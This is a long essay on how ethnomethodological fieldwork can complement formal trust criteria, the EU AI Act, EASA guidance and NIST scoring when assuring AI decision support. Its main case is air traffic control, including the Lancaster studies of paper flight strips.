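# Assuring AI in safety-critical work: what ethnomethodological studies add to formal trust criteria

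## Ethnomethodology, assurance and two ideas of trust

Ethnomethodology is the study of the methods people use to make their activities orderly and understandable to one another. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded it in the 1950s, and many of its practitioners have since observed technical work in control rooms, hospitals and offices. Assurance is the engineering practice of producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety. Both apply to decision support, software that informs or advises a person who makes the decision. Regulators increasingly have to judge decision support built on artificial intelligence (AI), whose workings even the developers often cannot explain.

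Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, report from two UK operations rooms that air traffic controllers have to learn to judge some conflict warnings spurious and proceed despite them. Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance or time apart, and a tool on the display warns them when it predicts a breach of that minimum. For example, a warning appears when a controller wants to let an aircraft climb. The controller has met this kind of warning on this kind of climb before, judges it spurious and clears the climb, and the aircraft never come close.

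An assessor must decide whether the tool that gave the warning is trustworthy. The log contains a false alarm, which counts against the tool, and a warning that a controller disregarded, which would look like negligence after a collision. Colleagues on the same shift could probably tell whether the controller had been skilful or careless, and ethnomethodologists study that ability.

### Accounts and rules

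Garfinkel came to ethnomethodology by studying jurors. People with no legal training had to settle facts and decide which witnesses to believe, in a way that they and everyone else would recognise as what a jury does. Garfinkel concluded that they were using shared methods, which a sociologist could describe. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), this became what Koschmann calls a "central recommendation" for sociology. Its main idea is accountability, meaning that the things people do to carry on an activity also make it understandable to those around them.

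An account is anything that makes an action or decision understandable to others, from a spoken reason to a completed form. "Accountable" here means more than "liable to blame". Vom Lehn (2017), in *Ethnomethodology*, explains it with Garfinkel's phrase "observable and reportable". For example, when a controller leans across to check a neighbour's display, anyone competent in the room can see and describe what the controller is doing, even if nobody has spoken.

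Most work goes on like this. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, call it natural accountability. When it breaks down, somebody asks for a reason and gets a situated account, which the speaker fits to the listener and the moment and can rephrase if the listener doesn't understand. Formal accounts, such as minutes or written explanations, can be used in different situations but are harder to adapt to any of them. Members of an organisation also have organisational accountability, which means being able to show colleagues and the organisation that an action was a proper way of doing the job. The controller who cleared the climb has to be able to show this if a supervisor asks.

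Rules depend on this background too. Vom Lehn points out that players make a ball game into basketball by playing it, and that they bring up the rules mainly when something has gone wrong. Garfinkel tested this by playing chess. Before making a move, he would swap matching pieces, which left the position unchanged. His opponents tried to stop him and insisted that this was illegal, but they could not name the rule it broke. Before the next game, they made him promise not to do it again. Garfinkel never found a game whose stated rules covered every problem that a little ingenuity could produce, and he suggested that every list of rules ends with an unwritten "et cetera". He found much the same with written records, as staff at a psychiatric clinic could make sense of files that looked badly incomplete to an outsider.

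A similar problem arises in an operations room. Suppose a procedure requires controllers to respond to every conflict warning. Controllers decide among themselves, case by case, whether looking at a warning and dismissing it counts as a response, and an assessor who has only the procedure cannot tell how they decide.

### Trust as a condition of doing anything together

The chess story comes from Garfinkel's 1963 paper, *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust" as a Condition of Stable Concerted Actions*, which uses "trust" in an unusual sense. Every game has basic rules, and players attach three expectations to them. A player expects to follow the rules whatever his own wishes or interests, expects them to bind the other player in the same way, and expects the other player to expect this of him. In Garfinkel's sense, people trust each other when these "constitutive expectancies" govern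 how they treat what happens between them. Jarske (2016), in *Social Beings and Social Actions*, a thesis on the paper, considers the last expectation the most important, because without it two people could follow the same rules side by side and still not be playing together.

Games also have preference rules about effective, elegant or customary play, which a player may ignore. Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, uses mixed doubles in tennis to illustrate how these differ from basic rules. The basic rules allow a player to hit the ball hard at an opponent's body. Club players may feel that a man should not do this to a woman, but the umpire will not penalise the shot, and everyone still recognises it as a shot. Breaking a basic rule is more serious because the other players may no longer understand what is happening.

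To show this, Garfinkel had 67 students play noughts and crosses with 253 people, from young children to adults in their sixties. Each student invited the other person to go first, then rubbed out that person's mark, moved it to another square and made their own mark, acting as if nothing were odd. Of the 253 people, 240 visibly reacted. About half asked for or demanded an explanation, and roughly another quarter criticised the student or claimed to have seen through the move.

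How upset people became varied with how they interpreted the move. Severe disturbance appeared in about 3% of those who decided that this was some new game, and in 29% of those who gave up on noughts and crosses without settling on anything else (it was a joke, a trick or a test). It appeared in 50% of those who kept to the original game and tried to fit the move into it, for instance as cheating. Garfinkel concluded that an event is most senseless to people still trying to keep the order the event has broken.

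The experiment's results are weaker evidence than they appear. The students reported on their own games, and there were no ordinary games for comparison. The scoring also built in some of the result, because subjects who behaved as though nothing needed explaining went into the "new game" group, while demanding an explanation raised the disturbance score. Garfinkel reported that disturbance did not depend on age, yet 27 of the 55 youngest children were scored as severely disturbed, against 40 of 145 young adults, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance in a test across all age groups. He also acknowledged that games are separate from the rest of life and that many adults stopped playing with no harm to the relationship, so he moved on to ordinary situations. In one, reported by Watson, an acquaintance mentions a flat tyre and a student asks, "What do you mean, a flat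 tire?" Such interventions produced bewilderment and indignation. Garfinkel later called them tutorials, and they work better as tutorials than as measurements because they reveal something people rely on without noticing.

Air traffic controllers constantly rely on trust. Before an aircraft leaves one controller's sector, that controller and the next agree the heading and flight level at which it will cross. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers consider it "bad" controlling to fail to deliver the aircraft as agreed. The receiving controller can plan around the agreed level without first working out the odds that a colleague will honour it. *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies* makes the broader claim that mutual understanding in technical work requires constant attention to shared expectations, along with displays of competence and trust. Gonzalez Martinez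 and Mlynar (2019) call this continuous work "practical trust" and treat it as something a researcher can observe as it happens.

### Trust as an estimate

Engineers usually use the word differently, to mean an attitude that a person has towards a system, which is justified when it matches how reliable the system is. The sociologist James Coleman gave this idea a neat formal version in 1990. Let p be the probability that the other party proves trustworthy, G the gain if so and L the loss if not. A rational person then places trust when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. (Watson's article prints the formula without its division signs, which does not affect the argument.) If a tool is right nine times in ten, the odds are nine to one, and relying on it is rational as long as the loss from a wrong output is less than nine times the gain from a right one. Those odds are far too low if the loss is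 a mid-air collision, unless the controller can tell which outputs are wrong.

Watson objects to treating trust as always the result of such a calculation. Estimating p means counting warnings as right or wrong, and people can only do that if they agree on what a conflict is and assume that others record conflicts in the usual way. In Garfinkel's view, there is no information without this kind of trust, and Watson adds that people who had to decide in every case whether to trust would never get anything done. He allows that trust is sometimes an outcome of reasoning, and his own example includes both kinds. A former motorcycle champion, asked on television how a rider could go out again after a high-speed breakdown, first gave grounds for confidence (a fantastic team, fantastic machinery) and then said that you have just got to trust what is around you.

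This seems right, but the assessor still needs p. Watson shows that an estimate of reliability rests on a shared practice, but such an estimate can still be accurate, useful and required by law. Background trust can also hide a misunderstanding. Jarske recalls a card game in which she had misunderstood a rule. The players kept taking turns without making progress, and for some time nobody noticed, because each player assumed that the others knew the rules. Control room staff could keep using a tool they had misunderstood in the same way.

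The field studies draw on both ideas and do not always distinguish them. Procter and Rouncefield cite Watson in support of their view of trust, then describe trust in a tool as having "contours", higher in some places and lower in others. Watson criticises other sociologists for something close to this idea of trust as a matter of degree. The two ideas fit together better if they apply to different things. A conflict-detection tool has no expectations of anyone, so it cannot satisfy Garfinkel's second and third expectations (an AI agent that negotiated with controllers would be a harder case). Controllers' trust in the tool is a finely graded estimate that they learn on the job. They also have background trust in one another, which lets them compare experiences of the tool, pass on warnings about its weak spots and recognise a dismissed alert as good work.

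### Plans and trained eyes

Two later researchers applied these ideas to technology and expertise. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of novices using a photocopier with a computerised help system, and published the results as *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). The designers had built the help system around a plan of the steps a user would take for each job. The machine could detect a button press or an open cover, but not the users' talk or puzzled looks. So when users misread an instruction but happened to do something that fitted the plan, the machine displayed the next instruction, and they took this as confirmation that they had done the right thing.

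Suchman argued that plans are resources for action and do not determine it. A canoeist may plan a route down a set of rapids, but once in the water has to respond to the currents. The plan still helps by putting canoeists in a good position to use their skills. An operating procedure for decision support is a plan in this sense, and so is a diagram in which the software advises and a human checks.

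Charles Goodwin, a linguistic anthropologist, studied how members of a trade learn to see. In "Professional Vision" (1994) he described archaeologists teaching a student to find traces of vanished posts from slight changes in the colour of the soil, using a standard colour chart and outlining the shapes with a trowel. Goodwin called this shared, trained way of seeing what matters in a trade's materials professional vision. Radiologists have it for mammograms, and controllers have it for radar displays. It can be indispensable, but an assessor should not simply defer to it, because it can also serve the interests of the people who teach it. Goodwin's other case, the 1992 trial of the Los Angeles police officers who had beaten Rodney King, shows this. A defence expert took the jury through the video frame by frame, teaching them to see King's small movements as aggression and the blows as measured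 responses, and the jury convicted none of the officers.

### Who assures what

Several parties share the work of assurance. The developer builds the tool, tests it and states what it is for. The operating organisation decides where in the work the tool will be used, trains the staff and monitors for problems after installation. Examples are NATS, which runs much of the UK's air traffic control, and a hospital that screens for breast cancer. The regulator sets requirements and checks the evidence. In Britain, this is the Civil Aviation Authority for air traffic control and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical software. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets stated requirements. The operator is the trained person who uses the tool and acts on its output. Operators usually have the smallest part in assurance, although much of the argument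 for safety may depend on them catching the tool's mistakes.

Much of the evidence used in assurance consists of formal trust criteria, which are general properties or scores set independently of any particular workplace. An accuracy figure is one example, and it is comparable to Coleman's p, the probability that a trustee is trustworthy. A safety case requires more than such criteria because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer, the operating organisation or both may have to write one. Since a claim about a given setting needs evidence from that setting, fieldwork (observing and recording work where it happens, and talking with those who do it) could have a place in assurance.

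An assurer starts by choosing criteria and studying the work that the tool will enter, then tests the tool alone and with the people who will use it. The assurer next addresses the explanations operators will get with the tool's outputs, and the teaching and record-keeping that let them know its limits. The safety case combines this evidence, and the regulator decides whether to approve the tool.

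## Choosing the criteria: what trustworthiness frameworks measure

Most of the criteria available to an assurer began as ethical principles, such as "Humans should oversee AI". Nobody can check a conflict-detection tool against that principle as it stands. Legislators turn it into a duty on a particular party, and standards bodies and regulators specify what counts as meeting that duty. A developer or tester then turns the specification into a test, such as a simulator exercise that controllers pass or fail. People choose words and thresholds at every step, and whoever carries out the next step has to make the choices they put off.

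### From seven principles to legal duties

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines were voluntary and set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In 2020 the group turned the requirements into a list of questions that developers could answer about their own products.

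The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, made much of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers, usually the developers, must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training and test data, write technical documentation and build in logging. They must also give users adequate information, design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these duties covers environmental well-being.

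None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone them, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. In the amending text, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will enforce the duties. Two years after the clauses became law, legislators still judged them too hard to apply without more detailed documents.

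A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This could apply to software for reading mammograms that reaches the market in early 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also changes how the Act classifies decision support. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety always is. A conflict-detection tool is clearly a safety component, but a tool that suggests an efficient landing order is harder to classify. Its developer may intend it only to save fuel, but if controllers come to assume that the suggested order keeps aircraft apart, a bad suggestion becomes dangerous. The tool's legal class would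 then depend partly on how controllers habitually use it.

Neither the Act nor EU aviation law applies to the UK control rooms that Procter and Rouncefield studied, but a British developer that wants to sell in the EU must comply with both.

### Aviation's own route

The AI Act affects air traffic control mostly indirectly. Aviation keeps its own regulators and approval procedures, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. The Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, which *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces.

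The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for drafting such rules. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning has four "building blocks". Every applicant must complete the first, a trustworthiness analysis, which describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. That assessment uses the expert group's seven requirements, with the questions adapted to aviation.

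The second block, AI assurance, covers how the developer built the system. Developers assure conventional aviation software by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement, which does not work for behaviour a model has learned from data. EASA therefore introduced "learning assurance", which requires the developer to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. This block also covers recording data for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

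A third block covers human factors, including the explanations operators receive and how people and the system share tasks. The last block, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains if developers cannot open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective.

How deeply an applicant must go into the last three blocks depends on how critical the application is and on its level. At Level 1 (assistance), the system supports a person who makes every decision and carries out every action, as with the conflict warning. At Level 2 (human-AI teaming), the system can select and carry out actions itself, while the person oversees it and can override it at any time. A tool that sent a climb clearance to the aircraft unless the controller stopped it would be at Level 2. At Level 3 (advanced automation), the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or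 is not involved.

EASA has also ruled out some applications for now. Air traffic software has four assurance levels, with level 1 the most demanding. EASA will initially refuse components at levels 1 and 2 that use models trained on labelled examples, because it has no accepted way yet to show that they meet the hardest objectives. It will accept models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level 4. These limits probably do more for safety at present than any wording about trust, since they keep machine learning out of applications where nobody yet knows how to test it.

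In November 2025 EASA responded to the AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that it covered Levels 1 and 2 and that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to carry the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include the rules on air traffic services and controllers' licences among those due for amendment. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second one. In late 2026, then, the developer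 of a conflict-detection tool had plenty of guidance about AI, but the binding rules were still mainly the ordinary ones for aviation safety.

### Human oversight, from principle to test

Human oversight appears in all these documents, so it is a good requirement to trace across them. The 2019 guidelines described three forms of it: a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system while it runs, or keep command of the overall activity and decide whether and when to use the system.

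*Article 14* of the AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that fit the risks and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

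Standards sit below the law, and the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write them on topics including human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute, records that a draft was open for public comment from August to October 2026. The Serbian institute's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), describes the document as "not specific to any particular sector", so its final wording will have to suit a control room, a hospital and a bank.

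The table below follows the requirement towards a conflict warning. Italics mark the words that somebody still has to interpret.

| Stage | Wording | What someone must still decide in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2019 | human agency and *oversight* | Whether the controller approves each output, monitors the tool or only chooses when to use it |
| AI Act, Article 13 | "*sufficiently* transparent" for users to interpret the output | How much a controller can read while talking to a pilot |
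| AI Act, Article 14(1) | "*effectively* overseen by natural persons" | Whether oversight is still effective when one controller is handling fifteen aircraft |
| AI Act, Article 14(3) | "*commensurate* with the risks, level of autonomy and *context of use*" | Whether a quiet night and a summer peak are one context or two |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | overseers can "*properly* understand" the system's limitations, as far as is "*appropriate*" | Whether this means knowing the manual's list of limitations or knowing which climbs set off spurious warnings |
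| EASA's definition of explainability | "*relevant*" information with "*appropriate*" detail and timing | Whether a reason is any use if it arrives after the clearance |

A tester eventually has to replace these words with something countable. In a hypothetical simulator test, for example, controllers receive 100 warnings, 20 of them spurious. They pass if they dismiss none of the genuine warnings and at least 18 of the spurious ones within ten seconds.

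The item has several open words, though they are easy to miss. Somebody had to sort the warnings into genuine and spurious. A tester can do this in a simulator by replaying the traffic without the controller's intervention and seeing whether the aircraft get too close. Nobody can do it in live traffic, because a genuine warning that the controller acts on and a spurious one usually end the same way, with the aircraft well apart. "Dismiss" could mean pressing a button or glancing at the display and carrying on. The ten-second limit is also a problem, because a controller who sees that a predicted conflict is eight minutes away may sensibly deal with something more urgent first, and would fail the item for doing so.

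The test can still be useful. A tester can ask experienced controllers to settle each of these points in advance and record their decisions. The result will then partly measure the tool and partly reflect what those controllers regard as good work.

### Rules and their application

Ethnomethodologists don't expect the next edition of the standard to close such gaps, because they think no rule can settle how it should be applied. Garfinkel made one version of this argument when he said that every list of rules ends with an unwritten "et cetera". The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known version in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

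Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two. Past 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and believes this is going on in the same way. The teacher can point to the earlier examples, but they also fit the pupil's version, since they all lie below 1,000. The teacher can give a further rule for applying the first, but the pupil may misapply that one too. If every application of a rule needed an interpretation, and every interpretation were another rule, nobody could ever apply a rule.

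EASA's "appropriate timing" could lead to the same regress. If guidance defined it as "before the controller has to act", a further document would have to define when a controller has to act, which depends on the traffic, the weather and what the controller has already agreed with the next sector.

Philosophers and sociologists disagree about what follows. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drew the sceptical conclusion that no fact about the pupil's mind or past behaviour determines what the pupil meant by "add two". On his reading of Wittgenstein, it makes sense to call an answer correct only by reference to a community's agreement. The sociologist David Bloor likewise used social conventions and interests to explain why people apply a rule one way and not another. In a published exchange with Bloor in 1992, the ethnomethodologist Michael Lynch argued that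 there is ordinarily no gap for such an explanation to fill, because for people who know a practice, the rule is inseparable from the ways of following it. Wittgenstein's text supports Lynch here, since Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows itself in what people do.

Lynch's reading is more useful for assurance. On this view, what counts as "effectively overseen" in a control room depends on a competence that controllers have and an outside assessor may lack. Adding text to the standard will not give assessors that competence. This doesn't make the criteria arbitrary, and controllers don't agonise over what their procedures mean.

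Regulators can reasonably reply that criteria are only minimum conditions. A tool that misses half of all conflicts fails on any sensible reading of "appropriate accuracy", and regulators can reject it without a philosophy of rules. The regress argument applies to every rule, including "keep these aircraft five nautical miles apart", which controllers follow all day with little dispute, so it cannot by itself show that AI criteria are defective. The argument matters where competent people would apply the same words differently, which seems much more likely with "effectively overseen" than with five nautical miles. A regulator could test this by giving several assessors and several controllers the same evidence about a tool and comparing their verdicts.

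The reply has a weakness, though, because under the AI Act a provider that follows a harmonised standard formally recognised by the EU gains a "presumption of conformity" with the duties that the standard covers. A standard that began as a minimum is then enough for most legal purposes. A provider of mammogram software could meet a sector-neutral standard on oversight and gain the presumption before anyone had examined what oversight involves in a reading room.

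### Trust as a score

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once tried to put users' trust itself into a formula. In a 2021 draft report, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, Brian Stanton and Theodore Jensen treated trust as depending on a user, a system and a context. Part of it comes from the user's general readiness to trust, and part from how trustworthy the system seems to that user. The second part combines the experience of using the system with its perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT), which in outline is

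PTT = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₉s₉

The numbers 1 to 9 stand for the characteristics accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. The weight p is how much a characteristic matters to this user in this context, and s is how sufficient the user perceives it to be. Accuracy of 90% might be plenty for choosing music but far too low for diagnosing cancer, so the same system can score differently in different uses.

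Ethnomethodologists such as Procter and Rouncefield object to treating trust as a fixed score for a product, because operators rely on the same tool more in some situations than in others. This objection applies less to the NIST model than to a bare accuracy figure, because the model includes the user and the context. However, the model adds its criteria together, so high scores on some can offset a low score on accuracy. Suppose that the weights sum to one, accuracy has a weight of 0.5, and the user rates it as badly insufficient, at 0.4. If every other criterion gets full marks, the total is still 0.7. No controller would clear a climb using an inaccurate tool because its privacy was excellent. The model also describes perceptions, so a well-presented but unreliable tool could score highly.

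The formula did not become a standard, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, does not include it. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

Simpler single scores are still used, such as the percentage of a tool's warnings that turn out to be genuine. Regulators and buyers want them to compare products, and a hospital or air traffic service choosing between two tools does need some common measure. But when two tools have the same score, which one is better can depend on what their users know about them. In an invented example, Tool A gives 1,000 warnings, 800 about aircraft in level flight and 200 about climbs. Its level-flight warnings are genuine 95% of the time and its climb warnings only 40%, so 840 of the 1,000 are genuine, or 84%. Tool B's warnings are genuine 84% of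 the time in both situations. Controllers who know that A is less reliable about climbs may do better with it, since they can act on its level-flight warnings almost without hesitation and examine the others. Controllers who don't know this may be better off with B.

Formal testing can address some of this. EASA expects a developer to declare the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and to show how it performs within them. A tester can report results for climbs and level flight separately, but must first know that the distinction matters, and the people most likely to know are controllers who have seen the tool fail on climbs. The objection is therefore a good argument against relying on a single overall score, but measurement is still needed to check an experienced controller's belief that the tool is bad at climbs.

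### The work that keeps a tool dependable

Even a well-divided set of scores describes only the tool, not the work controllers do to recognise its false warnings. Without that work, the same software would lead to needless interventions or, worse, a habit of ignoring it. Ethnomethodologists argue that general criteria leave this work out and so make the tool seem more dependable than it would be without its users' efforts.

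This complaint is out of date for aviation. The human-factors chapter of EASA's 2024 concept paper is about 35 pages long, nearly as long as the 38 or so pages on learning assurance. It covers explanations for operators, teamwork between people and AI, interface style, and how to manage errors and failures. In its September 2026 paper, EASA wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and warned against treating the parts of its framework as separate checklists. It also suggested that authorities ask applicants a question that an ethnomethodologist might ask: "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?"

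The complaint fits the AI Act more closely. Article 14 mainly covers how providers design a system. A separate article requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but someone on site again has to interpret those terms.

There is still dispute over what evidence should be used to answer EASA's question. The agency wants the amount of assurance to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. It suggests that AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work may need no special qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the output. Both ideas are sensible, but both depend on how people work. For example, a procedure may require a second person to verify every output, but that person may only glance at it when they are busy.

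Ethnomethodologists can clearly contribute here, but the supporting evidence is still thin. Procter and Rouncefield observed only two operations rooms, and a finding that controllers there handled spurious warnings well does not establish that others will. The objections also don't include a threshold at which a regulator should refuse a tool. An applicant could answer EASA's question with a procedures manual, a simulator trial or a month of observation, and these might well produce different results.

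## Studying the work before the tool is specified

Ethnographic fieldwork is most useful before anyone has specified the tool, because designers can easily remove a practice they don't know about. Ethnographers study people's activities by spending long periods among them, and a group from Lancaster University began doing this with British air traffic controllers in the late 1980s. A month of observation can reveal things about a control room that no manual contains, if the observer knows what to look for. Ethnographers who follow Garfinkel look for the methods that staff themselves use to keep the work orderly.

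### How fieldworkers proceed

A fieldworker needs permission from the organisation and then the goodwill of the staff. Controllers who suspect that notes about their shortcuts will reach a manager have good reason to follow official procedures while the fieldworker is there, so it helps to settle early who will read the notes. The fieldworker also reads the manuals to recognise departures from them. Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues (1994), engineers on the Lancaster project, report in *Cooperative Systems Design* that the software developers spent time in the control centre too.

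Fieldworkers begin by observing the work, without a list of questions. They might follow one flight from its first paperwork to its handover to the next sector, noting who deals with it, who glances or points at it, and who corrects whom. The Lancaster group was interested in the "working division of labour", meaning how a team shares out a job from moment to moment, regardless of job descriptions. Interviews alone would miss much of this because staff are so used to it that they no longer notice it. Asking them about something that has just happened works better.

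Most fieldworkers take notes. Procter and Rouncefield also recorded and transcribed discussions with 12 controllers, which lasted an hour on average. Conversation analysts, who study in fine detail how people organise talk and gesture, work from audio and video that other researchers can check. But Sommerville and colleagues found that only the ethnographer who had written the field notes could interpret them, which is a serious weakness in evidence that a regulator may want to audit.

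A finding in this kind of research describes how staff do something, supported by instances. Suppose an assistant props up one aircraft's paper strip in a rack, and the controller looks at that aircraft next without either of them speaking. This could be a habit of those two people. If it also happens with other people on other shifts, and someone complains when a strip that should have been propped up was lying flat, then it is a practice that staff expect one another to follow. The colleagues' reactions are the main evidence. They do not show how often the practice occurs or how many errors it catches, so an assurer who needs those figures has to get them another way.

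Garfinkel's stricter standard, "unique adequacy", is that researchers should become competent at the work they describe. Controllers train for years, so few fieldworkers in operations rooms meet it.

The Lancaster group had no model for passing its findings to engineers, so it devised one. After an initial period in the control centre, the developers spent about three months building general software for displaying flight information, while the ethnographer continued observing and reported back. In debriefing meetings the developers questioned the ethnographer, often about practices that looked hard to automate, and the ethnographer usually had to return to the control room for the answers. The developers then built a prototype, which the ethnographer tried first, standing in for a controller, followed by real controllers.

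### Flight strips in the London control room

The sociologists in the group were John Hughes, Dave Randall and Dan Shapiro, and the computer scientists included Ian Sommerville, Richard Bentley, Tom Rodden and Pete Sawyer. British airspace was already congested, and planners hoped that automation would let controllers handle more flights. Controllers had disliked most earlier experimental systems. The group suspected that the designers of those systems had built aids for one person at a screen, although controllers worked as a team.

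At the London centre, a chief, two controllers and two assistants typically ran each sector. Their radar showed where aircraft were, but they also had to know where the aircraft would be in ten minutes. For that they used flight progress strips, pieces of paper about eight inches by one inch. A computer printed each strip up to 40 minutes before the aircraft was due. The strip listed the flight's call sign, aircraft type, route, requested height and expected time at the next reporting point.

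The computer did not update the strip after printing it, so the team did this by hand. *Faltering from ethnography to design by Bentley, Hughes, et al* (2020), an article in the newsletter 1992 that summarises two of the group's papers, gives the example of a controller telling a pilot to climb to flight level 220, or about 22,000 feet. The controller wrote an upward arrow and "220" on the strip, crossed out the old level when the pilot acknowledged the instruction, and added a tick when the aircraft got there. Members of the team wrote in different colours. Anyone nearby could therefore see how far an instruction had got and who had dealt with it.

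The strips stood in racks in front of the controller, under headings for the points the flights would pass. Controllers kept rearranging them by time, height or likely conflict. When a flight needed attention, somebody would "cock out" its strip so that it stuck out from the rack. The national manual specified how far apart aircraft had to be and how sectors should communicate, but it could not specify which aircraft a controller should deal with next. The arrangement of the strips helped controllers decide, and colleagues could read it at a glance.

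*Designing with Ethnography*, a draft paper by the project's Lancaster researchers, concluded that marking and moving the strips was part of controlling, not just a record of it: "Keeping the strips straight is keeping the planes straight."

The control room already had a conflict alert, and a footnote in the same draft explains why many of its warnings were spurious. Controllers sometimes put two aircraft on conflicting headings "for now", to free airspace for another problem, knowing they would soon turn one away. The software had no information about that intention, so it gave a warning. Despite some early misgivings, most controllers were content to have the alert as a backup.

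The warning was a false alarm only in the sense that the controller's plan made it unnecessary. It was correct about where the aircraft would go if nobody intervened, so better radar or a more accurate prediction from the same data would not have removed it. To avoid the warning, the software would have needed the controller's next instruction as an input. A developer who knew only the tool's false-alarm rate could not have worked that out.

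### What the group advised

Because of the fieldwork, the developers decided to break two rules of interface design that had seemed obvious to them: that computers should do repetitive jobs such as sorting, and that users should be able to adapt the display to their own taste.

| Practice with paper | How it helped | What the developers built |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers put each new strip into the rack by hand | They had to read it and look at the strips around it | Controllers still place each strip, and the computer makes room for it |
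| Assistants fit strips into coloured holders according to the flight's heading | They notice errors, such as a familiar flight number with the wrong destination | The computer colours the border and checks the data, but an assistant still hands the strip over |
| Everyone uses the same strip layout | A passing supervisor can see that a junior controller is in difficulty | Users can switch between full and shortened strips but cannot otherwise change the display |

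The group also advised giving controllers a way to acknowledge any automatic change the computer made to a strip, so that colleagues would know whether anyone had noticed it.

Controllers who tried the prototype liked it, but the developers had not connected it to a radar simulator, so it was not tested with realistic traffic. The group inferred the argument for placing strips by hand from watching people work, and did not measure how many errors controllers caught with and without automatic sorting. Vortac and colleagues soon reported some contrary evidence in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control* (1993). In American simulator trials, they stopped controllers from writing on or moving the strips and found no clear loss of performance. However, the Lancaster argument was partly about rare errors, which short simulator sessions could miss.

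### Faltering from ethnography to design

Hughes, Randall and Shapiro called one of their 1992 papers "Faltering from Ethnography to Design". The developers wanted a list of the core activities and objects in air traffic control, separate from the details of paper strips, to build into the software first. The sociologists thought any such list would misrepresent work whose parts depended so closely on one another. They also struggled to say which requirements were critical when the developers asked. Shared terms also caused confusion, as when the developers said that their mathematical specification of an aircraft defined the "semantics". This baffled colleagues for whom meaning depended on who was looking and in what circumstances.

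*From ethnographic record to system design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992) describes ethnographers as a limited "bridge" between users and designers. It took more than a year for the developers to accept that their expectations had been unrealistic, and for the sociologists to accept that somebody had to decide what to leave out. The paper also acknowledges that technical change creates conflicts of interest, which better communication will not necessarily remove.

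The ethnographer, standing in for a controller, found several fairly minor problems with the prototype. When controllers tried the system, they found major defects that the ethnographer had missed. Sommerville and colleagues attributed this to technical aspects of controlling that nobody could learn just by watching. The result supports Garfinkel's stricter standard and means that fieldwork cannot replace trials with qualified operators.

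The researchers admitted in *Designing with Ethnography* that their confidence in the method's value for design was "as much a matter of faith" as of evidence. They had struggled to connect particular observations to particular requirements. The fieldwork could show that an action mattered but usually not how software should support it, so it mostly produced constraints, including things the system must not do.

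That result is disappointing for a designer who wants a specification, but it is more useful to an assurer. A tester can check the claim that "the system must not move a strip unless the controller moves it", and the field notes give the reason for it.

### What happened to the strips

British control rooms kept paper long after the study. London's area controllers still used paper strips when they moved to a new centre at Swanwick in 2002. In 2011 NATS replaced these with iFACTS, a system that predicts aircraft paths up to 18 minutes ahead and shows which pairs may come too close. In 2016 the upper-airspace controllers at Prestwick in Scotland began using iTEC, which also detects conflicts. Swanwick's terminal controllers, who handle traffic around the London airports, changed to electronic strips on touchscreens only in 2017 and 2018.

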